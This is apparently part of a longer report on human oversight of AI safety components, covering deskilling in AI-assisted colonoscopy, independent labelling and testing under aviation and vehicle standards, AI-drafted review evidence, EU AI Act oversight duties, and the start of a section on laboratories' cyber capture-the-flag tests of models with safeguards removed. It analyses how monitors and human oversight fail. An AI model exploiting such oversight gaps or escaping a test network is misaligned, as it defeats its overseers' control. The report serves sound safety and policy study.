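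The Polish centres already did much of their work without AI, which was off in 47 percent of the later examinations. If AI did cause the fall in detection, that much unaided work was not enough to prevent it. In Japan, endoscopists also worked both with and without AI, and their unaided detection did not fall. Neither study compared different amounts of unaided practice, so neither can be used to set a quota for it.

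Aviation has a similar problem with the autopilot. Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori cite *Flying the needles* (Haslbeck and Hoermann, 2016) as evidence that too much automation has weakened pilots' manual flying skills, which fits Bainbridge's argument that operators need regular hands-on control. But pilots can practise landings in a simulator, where they endanger nobody and see the result at once, while an endoscopist who practises on patients may miss adenomas and never find out. If the detection rate is 34 percent with AI, as in the illustrative figure, and practice restores the unaided rate to 28.4 percent, endoscopists would still find adenomas in about six fewer patients for every 100 examined without AI.

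Unaided practice would put patients at less risk if the software ran in the background and showed its marks only after the endoscopist had inspected a section of bowel. The endoscopist would then see what they had missed and go back for it. As with the safety net in PRAIM, they might search less carefully because they expected a second chance, so the hospital should record what they found before the marks appeared.

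### Planted errors and model updates

Hospitals could test individuals with recorded examinations in which some of the software's marks are missing or wrong. Everyone would see the same cases, with known answers, so results would not depend on which patients came in that month. The breast-screening experiments that gave readers wrong advice show that such a test can reveal who follows the software too readily. Those experiments measured readers' behaviour but did not train them, and someone who catches errors in a test may still miss them at work.

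Training on how the model fails should cover its specific weaknesses. Levartovsky and Kopylov point out that current systems do not warn an endoscopist who withdraws the camera too fast or leaves part of the lining out of view. They recommend teaching trainees about serrated polyps, which look different from ordinary adenomas and can also lead to cancer. Precancerous tissue in inflammatory bowel disease can look different from both, and Pedersen and colleagues warn that the software in their trial may not have learned to detect it. Some evidence suggests this kind of training might work. Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori cite *Framing the fallibility of computer-aided detection aids cancer detection* (Kunar and Watson, 2023) among research on prompts that encourage people to think for themselves.

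An update can make such training outdated. Pedersen and colleagues used version 2 of their software, so their trial does not show how endoscopists adapt to a new version. Before installing an update, a hospital could run the old and new versions on the same recordings, then show staff the cases where the marks differ. If the new version only found a few more small adenomas, a briefing would probably be enough. If it missed some adenomas that the old version had found, or marked much more harmless tissue, endoscopists should pass the planted-error test again with the new version. Retesting everyone after every minor update would take time away from patients and might lead staff to treat the test as a formality.

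### Trainees who learn with AI

A hospital can check whether an experienced endoscopist has lost skill by comparing their current detection rate with earlier ones. A trainee who has always used AI has no earlier rate to compare with, and may never have acquired the skill. Levartovsky and Kopylov worry that these trainees will not develop the visual search habits of good endoscopists.

The little evidence available does not confirm this. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025), endoscopists who had trained with AI later performed better on quality measures than those who had trained conventionally. But the study compared only six people, so differences in talent or teaching could account for the result. The less experienced Norwegians did not clearly improve or decline after AI, but each had done at least 100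 colonoscopies before the trial and so had already learned the basics without AI.

Pedersen and colleagues cite research that put the experience needed for an adequate detection rate at 325 colonoscopies in men and 539 in women. A training programme could therefore require trainees to perform many supervised examinations without AI, and record their detection rates, before allowing them to use it routinely. The programme would have to weigh this against patients' interests, because AI helps less experienced endoscopists the most.

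## Separate teams for data, training, testing and review

A hospital that buys screening or colonoscopy software gets a component that someone else has already trained and tested. If the builder's tests missed an error, staff may use the software for years before anyone notices. To guard against this, standards for aircraft, cars and industrial plants have long required that someone other than the builders also check a system. But a separate team checking a learned component can repeat the builders' errors if it uses their data.

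### Who checks whom in conventional standards

DO-178C, the main standard for software on civil aircraft, grades software from Level A, whose failure could be catastrophic, to Level E, whose failure has no effect on safety. At Level A, developers must meet 71 objectives, 30 of them "with independence". For verification, this means someone other than an item's author checks it. At Level C, where the worst effect of a failure is "major", only 5 of 62 objectives require independence.

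Separating the teams mainly helps catch misread requirements. Suppose a warning must sound below 500 feet above the ground, and the programmer takes this to mean above sea level. If she also writes the test, she will probably repeat the mistake there, and the software will pass. A colleague who writes the test directly from the requirement has a good chance of reading it correctly.

IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems in industry, requires a functional safety assessment, in which someone judges whether the whole system achieves the safety it needs. How independent the assessor must be depends on the safety integrity level (SIL) of the function, which runs from 1 to 4. The assessor can be an independent person at SIL 1, an independent person or department at SIL 2, and an independent department or organisation at SIL 3, but must be an independent organisation at SIL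 4. Where there are two options, the more independent one is the better choice if the technology is new or the developers have not built anything similar. A company that puts a learned component into a SIL 3 function therefore has a reason to hire an outside organisation. An outside assessor can catch errors that a whole department shares, such as too much confidence in its own design.

ISO 26262 adapts IEC 61508 to road vehicles and grades reviewers' independence by who they report to. Level I1 requires a different person, and I2 requires someone from a different team with a different immediate superior. I3 requires someone from a department or organisation with separate management, resources and release authority. The safety assessment of the most critical functions needs I3, because a reviewer may hesitate to report a fault if their manager has promised a delivery date. The review of the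 hazard analysis also needs I3, even for less critical functions, because an error there would reduce the scrutiny of all later work.

All three standards define independence by who does the work and whom they report to. That suits conventional software, where a tester can take the expected result from a written requirement. According to *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026), standards such as DO-178 are insufficient for AI because AI development starts from data instead of requirements. The label on a test image serves as the expected result, so a tester who uses the developers' labels depends on the developers for the expected results.

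### Where errors enter a learned component

Suppose a company is building a camera system that warns pilots on approach if there is a vehicle on the runway. The engineers first define the operational domain. If they write "daylight, no fog" and forget about low sun shining into the lens, nobody collects images with low sun for training or testing. A separate tester who works from the same definition will not find the gap. Data collection can also go wrong when the domain is right. If the company films only at airports with dark asphalt, the model may do badly on pale concrete.

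People then label the images. According to the National Academies committee, an annotator draws a box around each object and names it, and a missing, misplaced or misnamed box can damage performance. In Reason's terms, a tired annotator who skips a box has made a lapse and will probably box the next vehicle, but one who thinks vehicles on the paved shoulder don't count has made a mistake and will repeat it in every such image. The committee says researchers still need to develop tools for high-quality annotation.

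The developers set some images aside as a test set. If they pick frames at random from films of 200 landings, almost every test frame has a near-copy in the training set, taken a fraction of a second earlier. The model can then score well by memorizing the training images. To prevent this, the developers should put all frames from one landing, or preferably all frames from one airport, into the same set.

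Choosing the model with the best test score can inflate that score too. Suppose the developers have 20 candidates, each of which would be right on 97 percent of all possible images, and they test them on the same 1,000. If the models' errors were unrelated, the best one would score about 98 percent by luck. Models trained on the same data make many of the same errors, so luck usually adds less, but the chosen model's score is still too high on average. A separate tester can avoid this by keeping a set of images that the developers never see and using it only on the model they have chosen.

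An update can bring back any of these errors. New images need new labels, and a retrained model can improve on average while getting worse at dusk. Other parts of the system may depend on the old behaviour, as Waymo found when its August 2025 release caused cars to drive past stopped school buses. Whoever approves a release should compare the old and new versions in each condition, and should not be the person who promised the improvement. Monitoring after release can catch errors that this comparison misses, but only slowly.

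### Separate requirements for the data

The National Academies committee keeps the traditional rule that one team builds a system and another verifies and validates it. Verification checks whether the system meets its specification, and validation checks whether it suits its purpose. The committee adds that the verification and validation team should write its own data requirements for each learned component, and that a separate data management team should collect the data.

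For the runway system, the developers might specify 50,000 images covering ten types of vehicle in three kinds of weather. Testers who collected new images to the same specification would miss whatever it left out. They might think of low sun, snow ploughs or a vehicle with broken lights if they started from the pilot's task instead.

The committee also recommends that several teams draft requirements independently, and it considers good agreement between them an important sign that the requirements are valid. A method that biologists use to count fish in a lake can roughly estimate how many requirements the teams have missed. Suppose one team lists 40 conditions that the data must cover, another lists 50, and 35 appear on both lists. The second team has found 35 of the first team's 40, or 87.5 percent. If its 50 conditions are also 87.5 percent of all the conditions, the total is about 57.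 The two teams have listed 55 between them, so about two are missing. If the lists had only 20 conditions in common, the estimated total would be 100, with 30 missing.

The estimate is too optimistic if the teams think alike. Engineers who have read the same textbooks and accident reports may overlook the same conditions, and their lists will then agree well. It would help if people with different experience, such as pilots and the airport staff who drive on runways, wrote one of the lists. Even then, comparing the lists cannot reveal a condition that neither team could have imagined.

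The committee also wants independent teams to specify and collect the examples used to test the detector that checks whether a system is still within its operational domain. The test is then less likely to include only the departures from that domain that the detector's designers had in mind.

Separating teams can also stop useful information from reaching people. Uber's trainers knew about jaywalkers, for example, but that knowledge may not have reached its software engineers. The runway company should still keep test images and their labels from the developers, but anyone who learns of a new hazard should tell both teams.

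### A test that shares its labels

Suppose the runway system is required to treat the paved shoulder as part of the runway, but the labelling instructions do not mention the shoulder. The annotators label an image "clear" if the only vehicle is on the shoulder. This affects 2 percent of the images, or 200 of the 10,000 in the test set. The same people labelled the training images, so the model has learned to classify these scenes as clear. It also misclassifies 100 test images that have correct labels.

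The model makes 100 errors when measured against the labels, for a score of 99 percent, but it actually makes 300 errors and is right on 97 percent of the images. All 200 hidden errors are missed vehicles. If 1,000 of the images show a vehicle on the runway or its shoulder, the system misses at least one in five of those vehicles.

Whether a test reveals this depends on where its labels come from:

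| Who tests, and with which labels | Score |
|---|---|
| The developers, with the original labels | 99% |
| Separate testers, with the original labels | 99% |
| Separate testers, with new images labelled by the original annotators | 99% |
| Separate testers, with new annotators who interpret the old instructions in the same way | 99% |
| Separate testers, with new annotators and instructions based on the requirement | 97% |

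As long as the separate testers use the old labels, they cannot find the 200 errors, even if they work in another building and report to another director. That arrangement would satisfy a rule about reporting lines, but in the control-room calculation's terms, dependence is complete for these errors.

Random labelling errors do less harm to a test than systematic errors that the model has copied, because they make the model look worse than it is rather than better, which gives someone a reason to investigate. If the annotators had mislabelled a random 2 percent of the test images, a model that was right on 97 percent would have scored about 95 percent, because it would seldom have made the same error as the label.

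For the same reason, the new annotators do not have to be more careful than the old ones. If they mislabelled a random 1 percent of the images, they would disagree with the model on about 394 of the 10,000. A third person who examined those images would find 297 of the model's 300 errors and 97 errors by the new annotators. Examining only the disagreements is much less work than checking every image twice.

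Testers can start with a much smaller sample. If they relabel 150 images chosen at random, the sample has a 95 percent chance of including at least one of the mislabelled ones. With 300 images they can expect to find about six, enough to notice that all of them show a vehicle on the shoulder. The people relabelling the images should not see the old labels, since people who see an answer first tend to follow it.

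Relabelling can't reveal a vehicle that no annotator could make out in the image. If a dark van is hidden in shadow, both groups will label the runway clear. The testers would need another source for the correct answer, such as the airport's ground radar or its vehicles' position records.

### Guidance for aircraft, cars and industry

The 2024 issue of the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) concept paper on AI describes a process called learning assurance. It adds steps for managing data, training the model and verifying the result to the conventional process of working from requirements to code and then testing. One step is an independent check that the developers used suitable data sets and that the model performs as expected on new inputs. This check would reveal the shoulder error only if the verifier relabelled some images instead of inspecting records of how others had labelled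 them.

EASA is now turning its guidance into rules. In 2025 it proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI (NPA 2025-07) in response to the EU's AI Act. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that the proposal covers AI assurance, human factors and ethics for systems that assist people or work in a team with them. A second proposal will apply this framework to particular areas of aviation. EASA's terms of reference for the work include the regulations on aircrew and on the licensing of air traffic controllers, so specific rules on operators' competence may not come before the second proposal. The first proposal was open for public comment for three months, and by September 2026 EASA was moving towards the requirements for particular areas, according to Ryan's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (2026).

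EASA has drafted a third issue of the concept paper and accepted comments on it until August 2026. EASA says the draft adds reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and "advanced automation", in which the human user may be remote or absent. Reinforcement learning weakens the separation between data and training, because the system generates much of its own data as it learns.

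The aviation industry is writing its own standard through SAE International in the United States, which calls it ARP6983, and EUROCAE in Europe, which calls it ED-324. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation based on the seventh draft, describes a first edition that covers only models that learn from labelled examples before entering service and do not change afterwards. It excludes human factors and information security. At the time, the committee was working through about 1,800 comments from the first ballot and hoped to publish in June 2026. In late October 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed the standard as a draft, with a target date of 31 December. The page gave the same target for a report on human factors and mid-2027 for guidance on reinforcement learning.

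ARP6983 also limits learned components to functions at Level C or below, which keeps them out of functions whose failure would be hazardous or catastrophic. However, DO-178C requires few independent checks at Level C. If the new standard grades independence in the same way, a company could meet it with little separation between the people who prepare the data and the people who test the model. The case for more separation depends on how hard errors are to see as well as how severe a failure would be, and a shared labelling error is just as hard to see at Level C as at Level A.

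For road vehicles, ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) supplements ISO 26262 and ISO 21448. It treats a data set as something engineers must specify, design, verify and maintain, and it calls for a safety analysis of the data. A carmaker that uses it with ISO 26262 keeps that standard's levels of independence, but these concern the separation between people and departments, so a reviewer at level I3 could approve a well-written report on the data without looking at any of the images.

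ISO/IEC TS 22440 will do a similar job for industry in general. *Artificial intelligence*, the entry for Part 1 from the German standards body DIN, describes requirements for use alongside existing functional safety standards, so a company would presumably still follow IEC 61508's rules on independent assessment. IEC 61508 also requires people with safety duties to be competent for them, which should arguably include the annotators who decide what counts as an occupied runway. The series is unfinished, and comments on the committee draft of Part 3, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, which contains examples, closed in April 2026.

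According to these documents, data need the kind of control that engineers already apply to code. But neither the ARP6983 presentation nor the published scope of TS 22440 mentions who may label the test data. A company can settle this itself by making the testers responsible for their own labelling instructions, which costs little compared with a second full data set.

### When AI drafts the evidence

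TS 22440 also covers AI that engineers use to design, develop and verify safety functions. Engineers can now use a language model to draft a test report, and a reviewer can use one to summarise it. Even if the reviewer belongs to a separate organisation, much of what they know about the system then comes from language models.

In *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment*, which covers nuclear regulation, Adam Stein (2026) of the Breakthrough Institute, a US research centre, divides automation bias into two kinds of error. In an error of omission, the reviewer overlooks something the AI did not flag. In an error of commission, the reviewer accepts the AI's wrong finding despite evidence against it. Suppose an AI tool checks a 2,000-page reactor application and does not flag that a cooling calculation leaves out one pump. A reviewer who never looks at the calculation makes an error of omission. If the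 tool instead reports that the calculation meets the rules, and the reviewer agrees even though a table in the same document shows otherwise, the error is one of commission.

Errors of omission are probably harder to prevent in this kind of work. Stein wants every AI finding to link to the documents and rules behind it, which lets a reviewer check a wrong finding in minutes. But a missing finding has no links, so to discover an omission the reviewer has to read the application, which is the work the tool was supposed to save.

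Stein's evidence comes from medicine, aviation and air defence, because regulators have little experience with such tools. In one of the medical studies he cites, trainee doctors read 57 percent of electrocardiograms correctly without computer advice and 48 percent with deliberately wrong advice. In another, biased AI advice lowered clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 points without explanations and 9.1 points with them, but the difference between the two drops was not statistically significant. Clinicians in such studies usually decide within minutes, whereas a nuclear review can take months.

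Stein acknowledges that slow review has advantages. Reviewers have time to think, several people examine an application in turn, and they have to justify their conclusions in writing. But he argues that the slow pace also gives them time to get used to a reliable tool, get out of practice and assume someone else has checked. He cites an experiment in which teams were no better than individuals at responding to problems the automation had failed to flag. His argument is plausible, but it is still a prediction about nuclear regulators.

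Adding reviewers helps less if they all start from the same summary. An error in an AI summary of the cooling calculation can mislead the analyst, the technical reviewer and the manager who read it, just as an error in a shared set of labels can mislead every tester who uses them. Stein proposes that for findings that matter to safety, a qualified reviewer should form an initial judgement before seeing the AI's output. He does not want this for every finding because of the cost, which leaves open how to select the findings. If reviewers choose only from the AI's list, they will miss whatever it omitted, so they should also choose some parts of the application themselves.

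*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines how review changes when AI produces much of the work. It covers 802 developers at a business software company between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a target of doubling output with AI within a year, measured by the number of pull requests. These are proposed code changes that colleagues normally review before they take effect.

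Among the 564 developers active for at least three months, average output doubled from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. Some of this increase had causes other than AI, and the study's main estimate is that AI multiplied output by 1.46. The exact effect is uncertain because developers chose when to adopt AI and how much to use it.

Review changed as follows:

| Share of pull requests | Before | By April 2026 |
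|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by AI | About 19% | About 84% |
| Reviewed with a written human comment | About 39% | About 21% |

The number of pull requests grew 3.1 times, so the number that received a human comment rose by roughly two-thirds, even though the percentage fell. The number that no person reviewed rose about ninefold. The pool of reviewers grew only 1.5 times, and most of their extra work was approvals without comment.

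The company did not reverse more of its changes, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and his colleagues consider this evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but add that these measures miss some defects and maintenance problems. The company sells customer-support software and can often correct an error the next day, whereas an error in a reactor's protection system might show only in an emergency.

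A safety standard could stop a company from skipping human review more easily than it could stop reviewers from approving changes without reading them closely. If DO-178C requires a second person to check an item, a quick approval and a two-hour examination can produce the same signature. Reviewers may also use AI to decide where to look. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 79 percent of the developers surveyed used AI to understand changes or guide their review, and 25 percent used it to decide which changes deserved attention. This can help a reviewer find the important parts of a large change, but if the AI rates an error as unimportant, the reviewer may miss it too.

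The evidence on whether AI-written work gets less human review is mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from AI developers and found that the share of changes with a formal human review was typically about 8 percentage points lower when AI had helped write them. The gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the results by contributor, so it may reflect the habits of a few very productive people.

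AI can be a useful extra reviewer because it may catch errors that people miss. DO-178C allows a tool to replace a human check if developers qualify the tool by showing that they can rely on its results. This would be difficult for a general language model whose supplier updates it every few months. A company would also lose independence if one model both wrote and reviewed a change, because the model could misread the requirement the same way both times.

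Stein suggests testing whether human reviewers still catch errors by planting some in the items they review, without telling them which ones. For example, a regulator could take a copy of an old application, remove a pump from the cooling calculation, and delete any mention of the omission from the AI's summary. Reviewers who rely on the summary would miss the change, and a fall in the detection rate over several years would show that they had stopped reading the application itself.

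## Human oversight duties in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, a category that includes AI with a safety function in many products. Engineering standards mostly cover how a company builds and checks a learned component before it enters service, but the Act also covers the people who monitor it afterwards. The oversight duties fall on the provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market, and the deployer, which uses it. For breast-screening software, the provider is the software company and the deployer is the hospital.

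The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026. It postponed the oversight duties, relaxed the duty to teach staff about AI and moved machinery out of the Act's direct scope. It did not change the wording of the two main oversight articles, 14 and 26.

### What providers and deployers must do

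Article 14 is addressed to the provider. Under the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the provider must design a high-risk system so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance;
- remain aware of automation bias;
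- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or stop the system so that it halts in a safe state.

The provider can build oversight measures into the product or specify them for the deployer to carry out. For example, the provider can build in a stop button, but the deployer has to enforce a limit on how many machines one person may watch. In either case, the measures must suit the risk, the system's autonomy and the setting.

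Article 14 names automation bias but requires only that overseers be able to remain aware of it. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier examine how unevenly the Act divides responsibility between providers and deployers for reducing this bias. The provider must enable overseers to remain aware of the bias, but the deployer controls many of the conditions, such as workload and time pressure, that lead people to follow a machine too readily.

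According to the European Commission's *Article 26*, the deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the support they need. It must also follow the provider's instructions and monitor the system. If it has reason to think the system may be dangerous even when staff follow the instructions, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities. Employers must tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system in the workplace.

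The article leaves deployers free to organise their staff, so it does not specify a number of overseers or hours of training, and it requires no test. Deployers must keep the system's automatic logs for a period that suits its purpose, and for at least six months. Six months would be too short in breast screening, because a missed cancer may be discovered only after the hospital has deleted the logs.

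### Two people for a biometric match

Article 14(5) adds a rule for remote biometric identification, for example when a camera system compares faces in a crowd with a list of wanted people. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

The requirement that two people verify a remote biometric identification before anyone acts on it does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum authorities where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. This exemption can apply to work where a false match could lead to an arrest or a refusal of entry.

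Even where the rule applies, two verifiers may be less independent than they seem. Suppose each would wrongly confirm 10 percent of false matches. If their errors were unrelated, both would confirm only 1 percent. But both verifiers compare the same two pictures, which the software matched because the faces look alike. At THERP's high level of dependence, both would confirm 5.5 percent. They could reduce the dependence by using different evidence, such as a second photograph or an identity document.

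### Which products, and from when

The Act reaches safety-critical products by several routes:

| AI system | Source of the oversight duties | Start date |
|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, including remote biometric identification and safety components in water, gas and electricity supply | Articles 14 and 26 | 2 December 2027 |
| Safety components of medical devices, lifts, pressure equipment and some other products | Articles 14 and 26 | 2 August 2028 |
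| Safety components of machinery | Machinery Regulation, once the European Commission has added requirements for AI | By 2 August 2028 |
| Safety components of aircraft, cars, trains and marine equipment | Each sector's own law | Set by each sector |

Lawmakers moved the first two dates from 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027 because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The duties apply to products in the second row only if product law already requires an outside body to assess them. The Commission may also limit Article 14 for some of these products where product law gives equivalent protection.

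A European version of the Tempe test car or Waymo's robotaxis would therefore come under vehicle law. For aviation, the Omnibus requires rule-makers to take account of the Act's technical requirements, including Article 14. Article 26 is in a different part of the Act, so its duty to assign competent overseers does not carry over in the same way.

Older systems may be exempt from these duties. The Act applies to a high-risk system already on the market at the start date only if its design later changes significantly, although providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. The exemption also covers new units of an unchanged model. This gives manufacturers a reason to avoid updating an old model, even though it may need retraining to stay accurate.

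The duty of AI literacy in Article 4 has applied since February 2025 and covers all AI systems, not only high-risk ones. It originally required providers and deployers to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI. Since 27 July 2026 they have only had to take measures to help staff develop that knowledge, without guaranteeing that any individual reaches a particular level. The stricter requirement in Article 26, that overseers of high-risk systems be competent, will still apply from the dates in the table. Until then, a hospital could probably meet its duties under the Act by offering a course without checking what anyone had learned.

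### The draft standard on oversight

Article 14 does not define effective oversight in measurable terms, and a harmonised standard is supposed to supply the details. Following such a standard is voluntary, but it can give a provider what the European Commission's *General FAQ* calls "presumption of conformity": authorities presume that the provider meets the requirements the standard covers.

CEN and CENELEC (2025), the European bodies responsible for the AI Act standards, adopted exceptional measures in October 2025 to have the standards available by the end of 2026. They asked for a small group of experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts. The oversight standard, prEN 18229-3, was still a draft in autumn 2026, when the German standards body DIN accepted comments on it until 7 October.

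The contents list of DIN's draft *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) includes clauses that address several gaps in the law. They cover how quickly an overseer must react, what to do when real-time intervention is not technically feasible, how to test for automation bias, and the independence of reviewers in remote biometric identification. The draft separates continuous monitoring from intervention after an alert and from review after the event. It is intended mainly for organisations that put AI systems on the market or into service, and it is not specific to any sector, so a hospital or factory will still have to work out its own staffing. Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, has published a *Human oversight guideline* for the period before a final standard exists.

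### A learned model at a machine gate

Suppose a factory has a fenced cell where a robot arm moves heavy castings. Workers enter through a locked gate to clear jams. A model trained on camera images controls when the gate may open and detects when the cell is empty so that the robot can restart. A shift supervisor oversees the model from a panel outside. The most dangerous error is that the model classifies the cell as empty while a worker is still inside.

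The model is a safety component, because its purpose is to protect people. Before the Omnibus, Articles 14 and 26 would have applied to it directly if it counted as high-risk. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) uses a vision system that detects people as an example of AI that now comes mainly under the Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027. The AI requirements that the Commission has to add by August 2028 must reflect Article 14, but Article 26 is not on the list. The factory could still follow both articles voluntarily, which would divide the work like this:

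| Who | Duty | In the factory |
|---|---|---|
| Provider | Explain the system's limits | Warn that nobody has tested the model in smoke or on people lying down |
| Provider | Make intervention possible | Fit a stop button, and make the robot wait for the supervisor before it restarts |
| Provider | Specify measures for the deployer | Set the number of cells that one supervisor may watch |
| Factory | Assign competent people with authority and support | Name a trained supervisor for each shift, who may stop production without asking |
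| Factory | Keep input data suitable | Clean the cameras and keep them in position |
| Factory | Monitor, report and suspend | Return to padlocks and keys if the model may be unsafe |
| Factory | Keep logs and inform workers | Store each decision and explain the system before its first use |

Neither article gives the supervisor personal duties, though an employment contract or national criminal law might. If the supervisor misses a worker because the panel shows only half the cell, the provider has failed in its duty to make effective oversight possible.

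The supervisor therefore has to see the whole cell, including the space behind the robot, and know which cameras are working. They also need a count of the people inside that does not come from the model. Each worker could take a numbered key from a rack on the way in, so that an empty hook means someone is still inside. The panel should ask the supervisor to check the cell and the rack before it displays the model's answer.

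The Act does not specify how much time an overseer needs. If the robot restarted by itself and its arm moved at 2 metres per second towards a worker 3 metres away, it would reach the worker in 1.5 seconds. If the arm needed half a second to stop, a supervisor who pressed the button after 1 second could prevent the collision, but pressing it half a second later would be too late. It is much safer for the robot to stay still until the supervisor confirms that the cell is empty, because the supervisor can take as long as they need.

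But supervisors can start confirming restarts out of habit. Suppose the robot restarts 40 times per shift, and once in 10,000 restarts the model reports "clear" with a worker inside. A supervisor would encounter this error about once every 250 shifts, or roughly once per working year. Even a log with a confirmation for every restart would not show whether the supervisor had looked before pressing the button.

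Planted errors would provide better evidence. With the robot's power off, the factory could put a dummy in the cell, make the panel show "clear" and record whether the supervisor noticed. If supervisors caught the dummy in all 59 tests, the factory could be 95 percent confident that they catch at least 95 percent of such errors under test conditions. At one test a week, that would take more than a year. The tests would have to include night shifts and busy periods. Supervisors who expected a test might look more carefully than usual. The factory should also measure how quickly supervisors stop the robot and record whether managers ever overrule a decision to stop production.

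### Arguments for and against oversight

The best argument for the Act's approach is that it assigns responsibilities before an accident and makes companies design systems so that people can intervene. A provider has to consider what the overseer will see and how they can stop the system while the design is still easy to change. A deployer has to name someone with the authority to act, which would help in hospitals where, as Owens and colleagues found, nobody was clearly responsible for monitoring. Uber's car did not alert its safety driver when it held back its brakes, and a duty like Article 14's would have given Uber's engineers a reason to add an alert.

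According to the European Commission's text, human oversight is meant in particular for risks that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements, which include risk management, accuracy and robustness.

Ben Green, an American scholar of technology policy, objects that people often cannot do what oversight policies ask of them. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he surveyed 41 such policies and argued that they create a false sense of security. An agency can adopt a poor algorithm because an official will check it, and then blame the official when the algorithm fails. Green wants agencies to justify using an algorithm before they adopt it, and to provide evidence that the proposed oversight works.

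His objection is strongest when the overseer cannot check the answer independently. An official who sees only a risk score for a stranger has little to check it against, and so does a control-room crew whose instruments have misled both them and the adviser. The supervisor at the gate has time to look into the cell and count the keys. But even this supervisor may stop checking after hundreds of correct answers, just as experienced radiologists often followed wrong advice.

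Recent experiments support Green on slow declines in performance. In Tan and colleagues' inspection task, even people who were watching for a small loss of accuracy often missed it. The supervisor at the gate would see far fewer errors than they did. The factory's robot restarts 30,000 times a year, at three shifts a day and 250 days a year, so the model should make about three dangerous errors a year. If its error rate doubled, it would make about six, and each supervisor would see perhaps one more. No supervisor could recognise that as a decline, so the factory would have to pool its records with those of other factories that use the same model.

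The experimental results are less discouraging for visible errors, because participants in Jackson and colleagues' drone task adjusted to the aid's errors. This suggests that providers should make errors easier to see, for example by showing the key count beside the camera picture.

The National Academies committee observes that AI in medical imaging commonly advises a practitioner who remains responsible for the patient. In many safety-critical fields, by contrast, engineers are supposed to show before deployment that a system meets its safety requirements without human intervention. On this view, the factory's argument that the cell is safe should not depend on the supervisor.

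A simple calculation supports the committee. With three dangerous errors a year, a supervisor who catches 95 percent of them would still allow a restart with someone inside about once in seven years. Without a supervisor, a conventional laser scanner that stops the robot when it detects a person, and fails once in 1,000 demands, would reduce this to about once in 330 years. The scanner would serve the same purpose as the separate protection system in a nuclear plant. If both controls were used and their failures were independent, the interval would be more than 6,000 years. The real interval would be shorter because a stack of castings could hide a worker from the cameras, the supervisor and the scanner at once.

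The Act is therefore compatible with the committee's principle if the provider proves the system safe without the overseer and treats oversight as an additional layer, but not if the provider relies on the overseer to make up for a model that would not pass by itself. Article 14 does not clearly rule out such reliance. A clause in the draft standard limits the residual risk associated with measures left to the deployer, and it could rule this out if the limit is strict.

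### Meaningful human control

Johnsen and Park (2025), in *Meaningful human control in digitalization, automation/AI, and remote oversight*, propose a broader aim than oversight. The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from debates about autonomous weapons. They define it as the ability of a system, including its people, technology and organisation, to be controlled by humans to avoid accidents, within the limits of human abilities. They specify it through three stages:

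- In design, engineers analyse the safety-critical tasks, decide what to leave to people, and test displays and alarms with users.
- In operation, managers control workload, night work and changes to equipment, and give staff enough time to understand a situation.
- In learning, investigators look for the design and organisational causes of an accident instead of stopping at "human error".

At the gate, a task analysis would probably show that the supervisor needs the key count. During operation, managers would notice if one supervisor had gradually taken over six cells. After a near miss, investigators would ask both why the supervisor pressed the button and why the panel could show "clear" with a key missing.

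Johnsen and Park think people may need about 10 minutes to observe, understand and act correctly in a crisis. They treat 2 minutes as an exceptional minimum, based on the pilots who landed an airliner on the Hudson River in 2009 after losing engine power. The 10-minute figure comes from an alarm guideline under which an operator can handle six high-priority alarms an hour, so it describes a manageable workload more than a measured response time. Neither figure applies to pressing a stop button when a person is in plain view, but both are useful warnings for a provider whose safety case requires a crew to diagnose an unfamiliar fault in 30 seconds.

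Some proponents of meaningful human control consider it more useful than the Act's human oversight because it also covers organisational structures. The difference is smaller than they suggest, since Article 26 already covers overseers' competence, training, authority and support. Their proposal adds more on workload, equipment changes and especially learning. The Act requires deployers to report serious incidents, but Articles 14 and 26 contain no procedure for investigating an overseer's error.

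The proposal is based on a literature review, accident cases, interviews and workshops, so it does not show that organisations that follow it have fewer accidents. It is also harder to enforce than the Act. An inspector can check whether a factory has named an overseer and kept its logs, but would need much more time and expertise to judge whether the supervisor is really in control.

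## Configuration errors in AI laboratories' security tests in 2026

Before releasing a new model, AI laboratories test whether it could help someone attack computer systems. In a common exercise called capture the flag, the model has to break into a machine on a simulated network of fictional companies and retrieve hidden text. The model runs without some of the released product's safeguards because the laboratory wants to measure everything the model can do. Safety therefore depends on keeping the test network separate from real ones, so engineers have to close or restrict its internet connection and make sure that no fictional company shares a name with a real one.

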